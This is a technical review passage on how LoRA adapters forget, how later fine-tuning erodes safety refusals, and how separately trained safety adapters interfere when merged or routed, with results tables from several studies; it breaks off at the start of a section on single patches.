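*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) suggested that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning. Llama-2-7B was trained on code or mathematics, then tested on common sense and school science to measure forgetting. After 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model scored 0.545 and a rank-256 LoRA model scored 0.617. After training on mathematics, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.613 for full fine-tuning and 0.616 for LoRA. How much the adapters forgot depended on their rank, and they also learned less than full fine-tuning did.

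Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that this advantage depends on the training settings and can reverse when tasks follow one another. They compared the strongest directions of each weight matrix before and after training. Full fine-tuning mostly adjusted directions that already existed. LoRA added strong new ones, which they call intruder dimensions. A direction $y_j$ of the trained matrix is an intruder if

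$$\max_i \cos(y_j, x_i) < \varepsilon$$

where the $x_i$ are all the directions of the original matrix and $\varepsilon$ is a chosen threshold. In other words, an intruder resembles nothing that was there before.

Across training runs, the number of intruders correlated with forgetting at 0.97 on RoBERTa, a small model from 2019, and at 0.59 on Llama-2-7B. To test whether the intruders cause the forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the strongest one in each matrix after training. In one Llama-2-7B adapter for mathematics, reducing these directions to 30% of their strength undid a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the task by only 0.1%. Weakening original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse, so the effect was specific to the intruders.

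Shuttleworth and colleagues then trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. LoRA and full fine-tuning did equally well on the first task. After that, LoRA models of every rank deteriorated much faster than fully fine-tuned ones, and the lowest ranks deteriorated most. Each task had added its own intruder dimensions to the weights. They retrained the output layer for each task before testing it, so the damage must be outside that layer. A developer who merges one safety patch after another into a released model follows the same procedure, although RoBERTa is tiny by current standards and the tasks were all classification.

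### Spreading an update over more directions

A newer explanation looks at how evenly an adapter uses its rank. Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, measure this with the effective rank. If the update's directions have strengths $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_r$, and $p_i$ is the share of direction $i$ in their sum, the effective rank is

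$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big)$$

An update with sixteen equally strong directions has an effective rank of 16. An update with three directions of strengths 3, 1 and 0.1 has an effective rank of about 1.9, because the first direction dominates.

Ordinary training left much of the available rank almost unused. A rank-896 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B had an effective rank of 361. Sawada and Goyal added a term to the training objective that favors evenly spread updates. This lowered the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 19.6 to 15.3 on general encyclopedia text, so it forgot less, and from 4.77 to 4.38 on the training data, so it learned more.

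The benefit was much smaller at the ranks developers normally use. At rank 128, the same setting lowered the encyclopedia perplexity by 0.34. At rank 4, it made almost no difference, and a stronger setting made the adapter learn less. The experiment also shuffled the three training subjects together, so it measures how much of the base model's knowledge survives, not what happens to earlier tasks in a sequence.

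Intruder dimensions can cause forgetting, as the weakening experiment showed, but their total share of the strength is a poor guide to how much a model forgets. A similar measure, which covers all directions instead of only the strongest, gives the share of total strength in directions without a close match in the original matrix. That share was 96% after ordinary LoRA training and 97% after the improved training, which caused far less forgetting. It was 94% even after full fine-tuning. A method that only capped the strength of the update did nearly as well as the improved training, with an encyclopedia perplexity of 15.7, so the even spread may help mainly by keeping any one direction from growing too strong.

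### Replay and penalties

The simplest protection is replay, which mixes some old examples into the new training. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, tested a refined version called Dark Experience Replay, or DER. It stores old prompts together with the scores $z$ that the earlier model gave to every possible next token. Training then minimizes

$$L_{new} + \lambda\,\|f(x) - z\|^2$$

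where $f(x)$ is the current model's scores on a stored prompt $x$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the protection. The scores contain more information than the stored reply alone, because they also show how close the alternatives came.

A penalty on change can work without replaying old examples. Elastic Weight Consolidation, or EWC, adds

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{old})^2$$

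to the new loss. $F_i$ estimates how sensitive the old behavior is to weight $i$, so important weights become stiff and unimportant ones can move freely. The estimate treats each weight separately and describes the model as it was before the new training, so it gets less accurate as the weights move. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) applies a similar penalty to the LoRA weights and reports about 4 percentage points less forgetting than with ordinary LoRA. Stronger penalties protected more but slowed learning, and calculating the importance of the weights from a broader sample of old data helped.

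Another method, Learning without Forgetting, penalizes differences from the earlier model in the last hidden state on the new examples, rather than differences in weights. It also needs no old data, but it depends on the new examples resembling the situations where the old behavior matters.

### Orthogonal updates and their limit

O-LoRA, which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, introduced, gives each task a new adapter, freezes the earlier ones and pushes the new one into directions that they don't use. In the notation of *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning* (2025), the condition for task $t$ is

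$$B_i^T B_t = 0 \quad\text{for every earlier task } i$$

so no output direction of the new update overlaps with an old one. Training doesn't enforce this strictly. It adds a penalty that grows with the overlap.

Wang and colleagues trained T5-large, a 2019 model, on two sequences of mostly text-classification tasks and compared the results with training on all tasks at once. The scores are accuracies averaged over all tasks, measured after training on the last one.

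| Method | Standard benchmark | 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One LoRA adapter, trained on each task in turn | 43.7% | 1.6% |
| EWC | 50.3% | 45.1% |
| Replay | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| New adapter for each task, earlier ones frozen | 66.4% | 61.2% |
| O-LoRA | 75.8% | 69.6% |
| Joint training | 80.0% | 76.5% |

On the longer sequence, most of the improvement came from freezing the earlier adapters, and orthogonality added about eight points. The overwritten adapter's 1.6% accuracy is far below chance, so the adapter had probably stopped producing valid labels for the earlier tasks. Joint training was more accurate than O-LoRA on both benchmarks. The gap was narrower for LLaMA-7B on the standard benchmark, where O-LoRA reached 76.1% and joint training 77.1%.

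Strict orthogonality would eventually run out of room. In a layer of width 4096, each column of $B$ is a list of 4,096 numbers, and at most 4,096 such lists can be perpendicular to one another. A rank-8 update takes up eight of them, so the supply lasts for

$$\frac{4096}{8} = 512$$

updates. At rank 16 it lasts for 256. Fifty rules with a rank-8 update each would use 400 directions, about a tenth of the total, so most rule sets would not reach this limit. O-LoRA also tolerates some overlap, and a layer has room for far more directions that are nearly perpendicular. But Wang and colleagues tested no more than 15 tasks and left open how the method would perform with hundreds.

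Orthogonality can hurt the training of safety rules well before the directions run out. Forty rules that all call for refusal can share one output direction in a single adapter. Under strict orthogonality, the second rule cannot use the first rule's direction, so it has to produce the refusal some other way or in another layer. Models have several refusal directions, but nobody has shown that they have forty equally good ones.

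### Why orthogonal weights can still interfere

Two orthogonal updates can still affect each other's behavior, because both act on the same inputs and the rest of the network combines their outputs. Suppose that, at one layer, the first adapter responds to a dosing request by adding a vector of length 1 in the refusal direction. A later adapter, trained for fuller medical answers, adds a vector of length 3 in a perpendicular direction. Transformers rescale their internal state before the next block. If the state contains only these two vectors, its length is $\sqrt{10}$, and rescaling it to length 1 reduces the refusal component from 1 to about 0.32.

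A second update can reverse the model's decision to refuse without changing the refusal score. If the first adapter raises the refusal score to 5 and the compliance score is 3, the model refuses. A second update that adds 3 to the compliance score raises it to 6, so the model complies.

Some methods therefore restrict new updates based on what old behavior depends on, rather than on which directions the old adapters occupy. InfLoRA, as described in *Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (2025), keeps each new adapter orthogonal to the gradients of the old tasks. This protects old behavior more directly, because those gradients show which weight changes would affect the tasks, though only near the weights where they were computed. Guo and colleagues warn that changes to shared internal representations can add up over several stages even when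 every update avoids the protected directions.

### When task training erodes safety

A model can lose much of its safety training in a single later stage of harmless training. Alssum and colleagues first trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that looked harmful. They then trained it with rank-8 LoRA on school mathematics, film review sentiment, or code. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer, averaged over three tests, and the model's accuracy in mathematics after the mathematics training.

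| Method | Unsafe after mathematics | Unsafe after reviews | Unsafe after code | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% | 24.8% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% | 23.8% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 20.4% |
| DER | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 22.0% |

The damage depended heavily on the new task, so a safety patch that survives one kind of later training may not survive another. DER needed few stored examples. Even when a tenth of the new mathematics data was harmful, it kept unsafe answers at 2.3% with 250 stored examples and 3.5% with 50. Learning without Forgetting also kept unsafe answers low on that mixture, but they rose to 55.6% when a fifth of the data was harmful.

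DER made the model refuse more harmless requests, which the attack tests don't measure. In the run where a tenth of the data was harmful, the model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, compared with 3.0% for Learning without Forgetting and 1.3% for ordinary training. This is probably because DER's memory contained only unsafe requests and refusals, with no examples of similar requests that the model should answer. Developers who replay old safety examples should therefore include some of these harmless requests too.

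The damage accumulates over several stages. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with rank-16 LoRA on 5,000 examples each from medicine, law, code, finance and science. Their safety score averages refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and absence of social bias.

| After training on | Ordinary LoRA | 10% safety data mixed in | SafeAnchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
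| Medicine | 78.3 | 82.5 | 89.8 |
| Law | 61.5 | 73.8 | 87.1 |
| Code | 43.6 | 64.8 | 85.2 |
| Finance | 32.7 | 57.2 | 83.4 |
| Science | 24.9 | 50.9 | 81.6 |

The order of the first three subjects hardly mattered. With ordinary LoRA, the score after training on all three was between 40.5 and 44.9 in all six orders.

SafeAnchor uses 500 safety examples to find the directions in the adapter's weights that matter most for safe behavior, and removes most of each new gradient's component along them. It also penalizes changes in the model's answers to those examples, and replays them if the refusal rate drops by more than 5%. Most of the improvement came from removing the gradient components. After training on three subjects, a strict version of that step alone raised the safety score from 43.6 to 79.6, and the full method reached 85.2. The full method recalculates the directions after every stage,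 and without that the score fell to 80.1.

SafeAnchor still loses about two points per stage. If that rate held, the score would fall to about 52 after twenty stages.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues protected safety without any safety data by selecting new training examples according to their gradients. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), they argue that examples with very large gradients cause most of the loss of safety. Many of these examples have terse answers, which differ sharply from a chat model's usual replies. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on harmless instructions with large gradients and, separately, on the same number with moderate gradients. Attacks succeeded 18.4% of the time after the large-gradient training and 5.8% after the moderate-gradient training, compared with 2.1% before either.

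They also trained three models with rank-32 LoRA on general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order. The figures are attack success rates, averaged over the four stages.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Moderate-gradient examples only | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

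Rates varied widely between stages, so small differences mean little. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) was also inconsistent. On a second set of attacks, it raised Llama's rate from 27.8% to 31.0%.

O-LoRA did much better here than in Guo and colleagues' experiments, where its safety score was only 48.7 after three subjects. In both studies, the safety training was in the base model's weights, so O-LoRA had no earlier safety adapter to avoid. It may have helped in Bach and colleagues' experiments by restraining later updates in general, but neither study explains the difference. A test with the safety rules in their own frozen adapter would be more relevant to safety patches.

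### When safety training erodes other abilities

Safety training can do the same kind of damage to a model's general abilities. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 safety examples, first with supervised training and then with DPO on pairs of better and worse answers. IFEval measures how well a model follows precise instructions. StrongReject and WildChat are safety tests where higher scores are better.

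| Method | IFEval | MMLU | StrongReject | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 67.3 | 71.1 | 56.6 | 15.8 |
| Ordinary training | 43.3 | 69.0 | 99.9 | 59.4 |
| LoRA | 16.8 | 61.2 | 99.9 | 80.8 |
| General data mixed in | 59.2 | 66.7 | 75.7 | 17.6 |
| Orthogonal gradient projection | 57.7 | 70.0 | 94.5 | 45.8 |

LoRA did by far the most damage, which is surprising because LoRA adapters in the earlier studies made models safer with few side effects. The LoRA model also had the highest WildChat score, so this training may have changed it more than it changed the others. Its IFEval score was still 51.2 after the supervised stage alone, so an adapter that looks acceptable after one stage can do much more harm after the next.

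Orthogonal gradient projection removes the conflict from each training step. Sun and colleagues calculate gradients on small samples of general data, one sample for helpfulness and one for truthfulness. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span these gradients, the safety gradient $g$ becomes

$$\tilde g = g - U(U^Tg)$$

In the example with two weights, this would remove the first component of the new direction. A step of the same size then lowers the new loss by 0.064 instead of 0.1 and leaves the old loss unchanged, as far as the small-step approximation holds. Sun and colleagues prove that no other direction with this property lowers the safety loss faster.

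The protection covers only what the samples represent. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B, safety training cut the score on short factual questions from 3.3 to 1.6. Protecting helpfulness alone brought it back to only 1.9, while protecting truthfulness brought it to 3.2. The gradients also go out of date as the weights move, so the method recalculates them every few steps. Supervised training took 2 hours 56 minutes with the method and 1 hour 49 minutes without it, though mixing in general data took over 4 hours.

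A developer could use the same method to protect earlier rules, with one sample of examples per rule. Fifty rules would then exclude at most fifty directions, which is very few in an adapter with 40 million parameters, so the limit of 512 updates doesn't apply to this method. But one averaged gradient protects only the average loss on a rule's examples, so a rare case could still get worse while common ones improve. Sun and colleagues treat LoRA as an alternative and don't report combining it with projection.

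### Adding rules one at a time

None of these experiments adds several different safety policies in sequence and tests every earlier policy after each step. Mou and colleagues came closest when they added three groups of jailbreaks in successive rounds, but the desired response to every jailbreak was a safe reply, and the test gave only one overall score.

A proper test would record $a_{i,t}$, the success rate on rule $i$ after stage $t$, for every rule learned so far. With fifty rules that makes 1,275 measurements. Researchers who study sequences of tasks often condense such a table into the backward transfer, the average change since each task was learned:

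$$\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(a_{i,T} - a_{i,i}\right)$$

For Qwen3-4B, Bach and colleagues report backward transfer of −18.5 points with ordinary LoRA and −4.3 with selected examples. Because backward transfer is an average, it can hide a sudden failure on one task. In the ordinary LoRA run, the medical-question stage alone cut the model's accuracy in mathematics by 32.5 points. With fifty rules, compliance with one rule could fall from 100% to zero while the others held, and backward transfer would be only −2 points.

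Small risks also add up faster in a sequence than in a fixed set. The first of fifty rules has to survive 49 later stages, the second 48, and so on, which makes 1,225 occasions for a later stage to break an earlier rule. If each carries a risk of 0.1%, independently of the others, all the rules survive with a probability of

$$0.999^{1225} \approx 29\%$$

To raise that to 88%, the risk would have to be 0.01%.

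Joint training avoids these later stages, but the developer has to train on the whole set again whenever a rule is added. Growing from one rule to fifty means training a rule 1,275 times in total instead of 50. At the 150 seconds per behavior that Li and colleagues needed for Llama-3.1-8B, this takes about 53 hours on one processor, compared with about 2 hours in sequence. That is little extra computing for a developer who has the examples. Joint training also makes contradictions easier to find. When two rules require different answers to the same request, the model keeps making errors on at least one of them during training. In a sequence, the newest rule usually works and the older one fails, which the developer discovers only by testing the older rule again.

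## Combining adapters that were trained separately

A developer can also train each rule into its own adapter and combine the adapters afterwards. Training a new rule then doesn't overwrite earlier ones, and the developer can remove a rule by leaving out its adapter. Adapters can be merged without losing rank, but each one then acts on every input, including requests its training never covered. Routing avoids this by activating only the adapter relevant to each input, but it fails whenever the system picks the wrong one.

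### Adding, concatenating and routing

The simplest merge adds the updates together:

$$W' = W + \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i B_iA_i$$

where the weight $c_i$ sets the strength of adapter $i$. The rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks, so $n$ updates of rank $r$ can add up to an update of rank $nr$. They reach that rank if their input directions are linearly independent and their output directions are too. Fifty rank-16 adapters can therefore form an update of rank 800, and a layer of width 4096 has room for it.

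Concatenation places the $B$ matrices side by side and stacks the $A$ matrices on top of each other. For two adapters,

$$\begin{pmatrix} B_1 & B_2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} A_1 \\ A_2 \end{pmatrix} = B_1A_1 + B_2A_2$$

so the model behaves exactly as it would after adding. Only the storage differs. Concatenation keeps the merged adapter as two thin matrices of rank $nr$, while adding produces a full-sized matrix.

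A third kind of merge averages the $B$ matrices and the $A$ matrices separately, which keeps the rank at $r$ but changes the result:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(B_1+B_2)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}(A_1+A_2) = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1\right)$$

Each adapter keeps a quarter of its strength, and the last two terms connect one rule's condition to the other's response. A request for a nerve agent might then trigger part of the referral meant for quarry operators. With ten adapters, each keeps 1% of its strength and there are 90 such cross terms. The damage is smaller if all the adapters started from the same random $A$ and training changed it little, because the cross terms are then close to the adapters' own updates and the result is close to an ordinary average of those updates.

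Routing leaves the adapters separate. For each input, a router chooses one of them, and the others have no effect. Some systems combine routing with merging by choosing a few likely adapters and merging only those.

### Why merged adapters interfere

Suppose two adapters each teach a refusal rule, and the vectors for their conditions have length 1 and lie 60 degrees apart. Trained alone, each adapter gives its own condition a push of 1 toward refusal and the other condition a push of 0.5. Adding the adapters gives each condition 1.5. A harmless question that gets 0.3 from each adapter now gets 0.6, so a model that refuses above 0.5 would refuse it. Training on both sets of examples together would have reduced both contributions by a third. Each condition would then get 1 and the harmless question 0.4, so the model would still answer it.

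The same effect can add up over many adapters. Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *PALETTE*, give a bound for adapters that each change how a model treats one subject. Let $h$ be an input to the layer that lies outside all of these subjects, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest change that any single adapter makes to the layer's output for it. Then

$$\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta W_i h\Big\| \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\Delta W_i h\| \;\le\; n\varepsilon$$

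so the worst-case change grows linearly with the number of adapters. If a full refusal takes a push of 1 and each adapter changes off-topic inputs by 0.02, fifty adapters could together produce a full refusal. If their effects pointed in unrelated directions, the total would typically be only about 0.14. Refusal rules are probably closer to the worst case because they all push the same way. For an input that belongs to one adapter's subject, the same reasoning limits how far the others can disturb that adapter's work.

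The bound covers a single linear mapping with a fixed input. In a deep network, merged adapters in early layers change what later layers receive, so an $\varepsilon$ measured for each adapter alone no longer applies there. Nonlinear steps can also create spillover that testing each adapter separately would miss. If a neuron stays at zero until its input exceeds 1, two adapters that each raise the input by 0.6 have no effect separately but activate the neuron together. Tan and colleagues therefore claim no guarantee for a whole transformer block or for the model's refusals. Training also doesn't guarantee a small $\varepsilon$ on new inputs, since it only encourages one on the training examples.

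### Scale and conflicting signs

Adding and averaging go wrong in opposite ways. Suppose each of five adapters makes a change $c$ that they all share, such as a shift toward shorter answers, and a change $u_i$ of its own. Their sum is

$$5c + u_1 + \dots + u_5$$

so the shared change is five times too strong. Their average is

$$c + \tfrac{1}{5}(u_1 + \dots + u_5)$$

which gets the shared change right but leaves each individual change at a fifth of its intended strength. No single weight fixes both problems.

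Back and colleagues saw this kind of collapse when they trained one adapter for each of 15 research papers. For every question, their system retrieved the three adapters that seemed most relevant and merged them. Plain concatenation did far worse than any other method, because adding three updates makes the total three times as large as their average. Dividing every $A$ and $B$ by $\sqrt{3}$ reduces each product to a third. The scale of the update was the problem, since concatenation with this correction did about as well as averaging the $A$ and $B$ matrices separately, even though the merged adapter still had three times the rank.

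The best method in that test was TIES, which is designed to resolve conflicts between adapters one weight at a time. For example, three adapters might change the same weight by +0.8, +0.1 and −0.5.

1. Trim: TIES sets the smallest changes in each adapter to zero, which here removes the +0.1.
2. Elect a sign: it compares the total positive change (0.8) with the total negative change (0.5) and keeps the larger side.
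3. Merge: it averages only the remaining changes with the chosen sign, which gives +0.8.

An ordinary average would have been about +0.13, too small for either of the adapters that disagree. TIES keeps one adapter's full change at this weight and discards the other's. This is risky for a safety rule because the larger total decides the sign, so a small safety adapter would have its changes discarded in most conflicts with a large mathematics adapter.

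Merging the adapters with TIES worked almost as well as training a single adapter on all the papers. DARE, which deletes weight changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate, did worse, probably because it deleted some changes that the stored facts depended on.

In another test, Back and colleagues merged one to five adapters with TIES and asked questions only about the papers those adapters had learned, so retrieval was in effect perfect. The answers still got steadily worse as the number of adapters rose.

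These adapters stored facts, and weakening an adapter may affect a rule more or less than a fact. One of the medical-bias adapters described earlier worked fully at 80% strength but became unreliable at 60%. Averaging five adapters reduces each to 20% strength.

### Merging mathematics, code and safety

The experiment most relevant to safety is in *LoRI* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025), which trained four rank-32 adapters for Llama-3-8B, one each for language understanding, mathematics, code and safety (refusing harmful requests), and then merged them. The code score below is the share of programming problems the model solved at least once in ten attempts, and the safety score is the share of harmful requests it refused.

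| Adapters | Language | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, each used alone | 87.1 | 64.4 | 50.8 | 91.6 |
| LoRA, concatenated | 85.0 | 57.8 | 22.3 | 84.4 |
| LoRA, $A$ and $B$ summed separately | 84.8 | 54.1 | 23.3 | 79.4 |
| LoRA, TIES | 72.6 | 24.0 | 51.7 | 77.8 |
| LoRI, each used alone | 87.3 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 92.8 |
| LoRI, concatenated | 83.2 | 55.8 | 62.2 | 86.6 |

Ordinary merging hurt code and safety most. Refusals fell from 91.6% to 84.4%, which nearly doubled the share of harmful requests that got through, from 8.4% to 15.6%. On Mistral-7B, concatenation roughly tripled that share, from 8.1% to 24.4%, while the code score fell by only about one point, so the ability that suffers most depends on the model. On Llama, the code score was just as low (21.8) when Zhang and colleagues left out the safety adapter and merged only the other three, so the safety adapter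 didn't cause the damage to code.

Part of the loss may come from scaling each adapter down rather than from interference between adapters. The four-adapter merges of ordinary LoRA gave each adapter a weight of 0.4, and the comparison doesn't include the safety adapter alone at that weight. When a rule fails after merging, running its adapter alone at the weight used in the merge is a good first test, because a larger weight can fix weakening but may make interference worse.

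LoRI, the method in the last two rows, is designed to prevent interference by changing how the adapters are trained. It gives each adapter a random $A$, which stays frozen while $B$ is trained. Random directions in a wide layer are nearly perpendicular, so the finished updates barely overlap. This almost eliminated the damage to code, but safety still fell by six points. Perpendicular updates can still interfere, as the earlier dosing example showed.

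Zhang and colleagues conclude that merging is not enough where safety has to be dependable. They recommend training a safety adapter first and using it as the starting point for each task adapter. With ordinary LoRA, the task training erased much of the safety behavior, especially after about 170,000 examples of language understanding. A version of LoRI that trains only a tenth of the entries in $B$ preserved it best. Because each task adapter has its own copy of the safety training, a developer who changes a safety rule has to retrain them all.

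### Adapters from public collections

Developers who merge other people's adapters also have to check that each one works at all. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) combined four public adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, made for mathematics, code, general language tasks and medicine, and measured how much the merge damaged the model's existing abilities. GSM8K is the set of grade-school math problems from earlier experiments, and HumanEval tests programming.

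| Merge | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| No adapters | 70.7% | 62.8% |
| Sum at full strength | 60.3% | 44.5% |
| Sum at half strength | 70.5% | 56.1% |
| TIES | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| DARE | 62.2% | 45.7% |

Merging the adapters at full strength lowered the GSM8K mathematics score by 10.5 points, close to the 10.6-point loss expected from adding their separate effects. Applied alone, the code adapter lowered the score by 2.2 points, the mathematics adapter by 4.7 and the general one by 5.3, while the medical adapter raised it by 1.6. So the adapters probably didn't need to conflict with one another to cause the damage, because their side effects added up. However, adding the separate effects doesn't predict the result on Mistral-7B, where two adapters changed the score by +2.9 and −13.3 points separately but lowered it by only 5.1 together. Testing adapters separately can therefore warn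 of a loss, but it can't replace testing the merge.

The good result at half strength is weak evidence that the adapters still worked after merging, because none of them had clearly improved performance on its own subject beforehand. The mathematics adapter, for example, raised the score on a harder math test by one point, which is within the margin of error. The adapters had therefore added almost no new behavior that merging at half strength could remove. Halving the strength of a safety rule, by contrast, could disable it.

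One defective adapter can make merging look far more harmful than it is. Aharon and colleagues found an adapter offered for Llama-3.1 whose settings listed the older Llama-3 as its base model. They also found a supposed code adapter that barely changed the weights. When they replaced the sound code and medical adapters with these two, the drop in GSM8K score grew from 9.2 to 21.7 points. (The 9.2 comes from a rerun with newer test software; the earlier figure was 10.5.) Nearly all the extra damage came from the adapter for the wrong model. Its size may also have contributed, since its norm was almost three times that of the largest sound adapter.

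Comparing the declared base model with the actual one caught this adapter. A quick check of the model's output would have missed it, because on ten short prompts the adapter changed the predicted next word no more than some of the sound adapters did. Of 80 public adapters found by searching for two popular models, only six both matched the exact model version and noticeably changed the weights. Most of the others would presumably work on the model their makers intended.

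Replacing the two defective adapters raised the GSM8K score of the ordinary sum by 12.4 points. For the set with no defective adapters, making the adapters perpendicular before adding them raised the score only from 61.5% to 63.5%. None of the adapters in this study was trained on a safety rule.

### How much real adapters overlap

Adapters that use the same directions may reinforce or oppose each other, while adapters that use separate directions take up more of the layer's available directions. In *LORASPACE*, Sathiyalogeswaran, De Silva and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap in five collections of adapters. They stacked each collection's adapter matrices and counted the directions needed to keep 99% of the total squared strength. Without overlap, that count would be close to the sum of the adapters' ranks.

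| Collection | Adapters | Sum of ranks | Directions needed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image models, collection A | 11 | 784 | 446 | 57% |
| Image models, collection B | 17 | 1,112 | 521 | 47% |
| Image models, collection C | 17 | 1,792 | 819 | 46% |
| LoRA-Hub, related language tasks | 48 | 768 | 474 | 62% |
| LoRA-Retriever, varied language tasks | 48 | 384 | 368 | 96% |

A low share doesn't always mean the adapters learned similar things. In the image collections, the ranks often add up to more than the layer's width, so some overlap is unavoidable. The language collections are more informative. The LoRA-Hub adapters needed about 30% fewer directions than comparable random ones, apparently because their tasks are related. The LoRA-Retriever adapters, chosen for variety, overlapped no more than random ones.

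In the full LoRA-Hub collection of 196 adapters, each of the first 64 added about eleven new directions, and each later one added about one. At rank 16, the ranks of 64 adapters add up to 1,024, which is the width of the layer. The layer was therefore running out of unused directions, whether or not the later tasks differed from the earlier ones.

Forty refusal adapters would probably overlap more than the varied language adapters, because they can all use the same refusal. The overlap itself would do no harm as long as the merge doesn't apply that refusal forty times. A developer can count directions to see when a layer is filling up, but can't tell from the count whether two rules that use the same direction conflict.

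Sathiyalogeswaran and colleagues also used the shared directions to merge image adapters, and the resulting images matched the prompts better than those from an ordinary merge. The adapters supplied styles and subjects, such as a type of lighting or a character, so the result is only weak evidence about rules of behavior. Scale was again a likely cause of the difference, because the ordinary merge added the adapters at full strength while the new method averaged them. Other merges that averaged the adapters and had the same reduced rank did equally well without the shared directions.

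### When the router is wrong

With perfect routing, several small adapters can hold more than a single large adapter of the same total size can, as the phone-book test showed. Practical routers can cancel that gain. When Back and colleagues chose one of their 15 paper adapters by comparing the question's text with each paper's text, the answers were worse than those from one adapter trained on all the papers.

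They found a similar loss on long documents, which they split into chunks, training one rank-4 adapter per chunk. For comparison, they trained one rank-16 adapter on the whole document. NarrativeQA contains questions about stories and is scored by how closely each answer matches a reference answer. QuALITY contains multiple-choice questions about articles and is scored by percent accuracy.

| Setup | Llama-3.1-8B, NarrativeQA | Llama-3.1-8B, QuALITY | Qwen3-8B, NarrativeQA | Qwen3-8B, QuALITY |
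|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 13.1 | 32.0 | 16.4 | 26.1 |
| One adapter for the whole document | 27.1 | 42.4 | 25.8 | 44.1 |
| Router picks one chunk adapter | 20.0 | 37.8 | 19.1 | 39.5 |
| Router picks three, merged with TIES | 22.4 | 42.4 | 21.2 | 46.3 |

Merging three adapters made up the whole loss on QuALITY but only part of it on NarrativeQA. Questions about a story often depend on several passages, and no adapter trained on a single chunk has learned them all. Better routers may not be easy to find either. Three other routers that choose adapters from the input tokens gave no consistent improvement. One scored 21.9 against 19.1 on NarrativeQA with Qwen, but 33.7 against 37.8 on QuALITY with Llama.

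Merging several candidate adapters is better than using only the router's first choice when the higher chance of including the right adapter outweighs the damage from merging. Suppose the router's first choice is right 70% of the time, and the right adapter is among its top three 90% of the time. If an adapter works 85% as well after merging as it does alone, merging the top three succeeds in about $0.90 \times 0.85 = 77\%$ of cases, compared with 70% for the first choice alone. If it works only 75% as well, the merged success rate falls to about 68%, and the first choice alone is better.

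To choose the right adapter for a behavioral rule, a router must recognize when the rule applies. If it misses a disguised request, the rule's adapter isn't used, however well it learned the rule. If the router is right 95% of the time and each rule holds 99% of the time when its adapter is active, each rule works in about 94% of cases. If failures are independent, all fifty rules then hold in only about 5% of test rounds, compared with 60% without routing errors. But a router that can choose no adapter leaves the base model unchanged on ordinary requests, which prevents spillover as long as the router recognizes them.

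### One adapter, a merge or a router

A shared adapter is the best choice for rules with similar conditions, provided the developer has training examples for all of them. Joint training can correct errors where two rules overlap, as they would in a detailed weapons policy. A single adapter can run out of capacity, but it has ample room for fifty rules according to the storage estimates.

Merging makes sense when the developer has a few adapters but not their training data, especially if rules from several adapters must apply to the same reply. A router that picks only one adapter can't enforce both a rule about tone and a rule about doses if they were trained into separate adapters. The developer should choose the merging weights by testing every rule and the harmless requests closest to it, because tests of general ability favor merges that barely change the model. Those tests should use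 different examples from the final evaluation.

Routing works best when a known setting, such as the product a customer has opened or an app's language, determines which adapter to use, so the router doesn't have to predict it from the wording of the request. Routing is a poor choice for rules that users will try to evade, because those rules should stay active on every input. A company could put these rules in one shared adapter, train each product's adapter with the shared one switched on, and route only between the product adapters.

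Zhang and colleagues merged four adapters, Back and colleagues at most five, and Aharon and colleagues at most six. Spillover too small to notice with four adapters could be more than twelve times as large with fifty, so only testing the full merge can show whether it is safe.

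## What this means for modular safety patches

Safety patches are appealing because they could work like software patches. A developer could fix one fault, ship a small file and withdraw it if it causes trouble. Safety patches can be that small, and a single one can make a model much safer. But they often make a model refuse harmless requests related to the fault, and in a test that combined three patches, the first lost most of its effect. A developer with a growing list of fixes should therefore plan to retrain one adapter on all of them and stack separate patches only as a stopgap.

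Treating patches as separate modules rests on four premises:

- A fix is local: it corrects the fault in every form and changes nothing else.
- Patches don't disturb one another.
- The order in which a developer adds them doesn't matter.
- Removing a patch restores the earlier behavior.

### What a single patch can do

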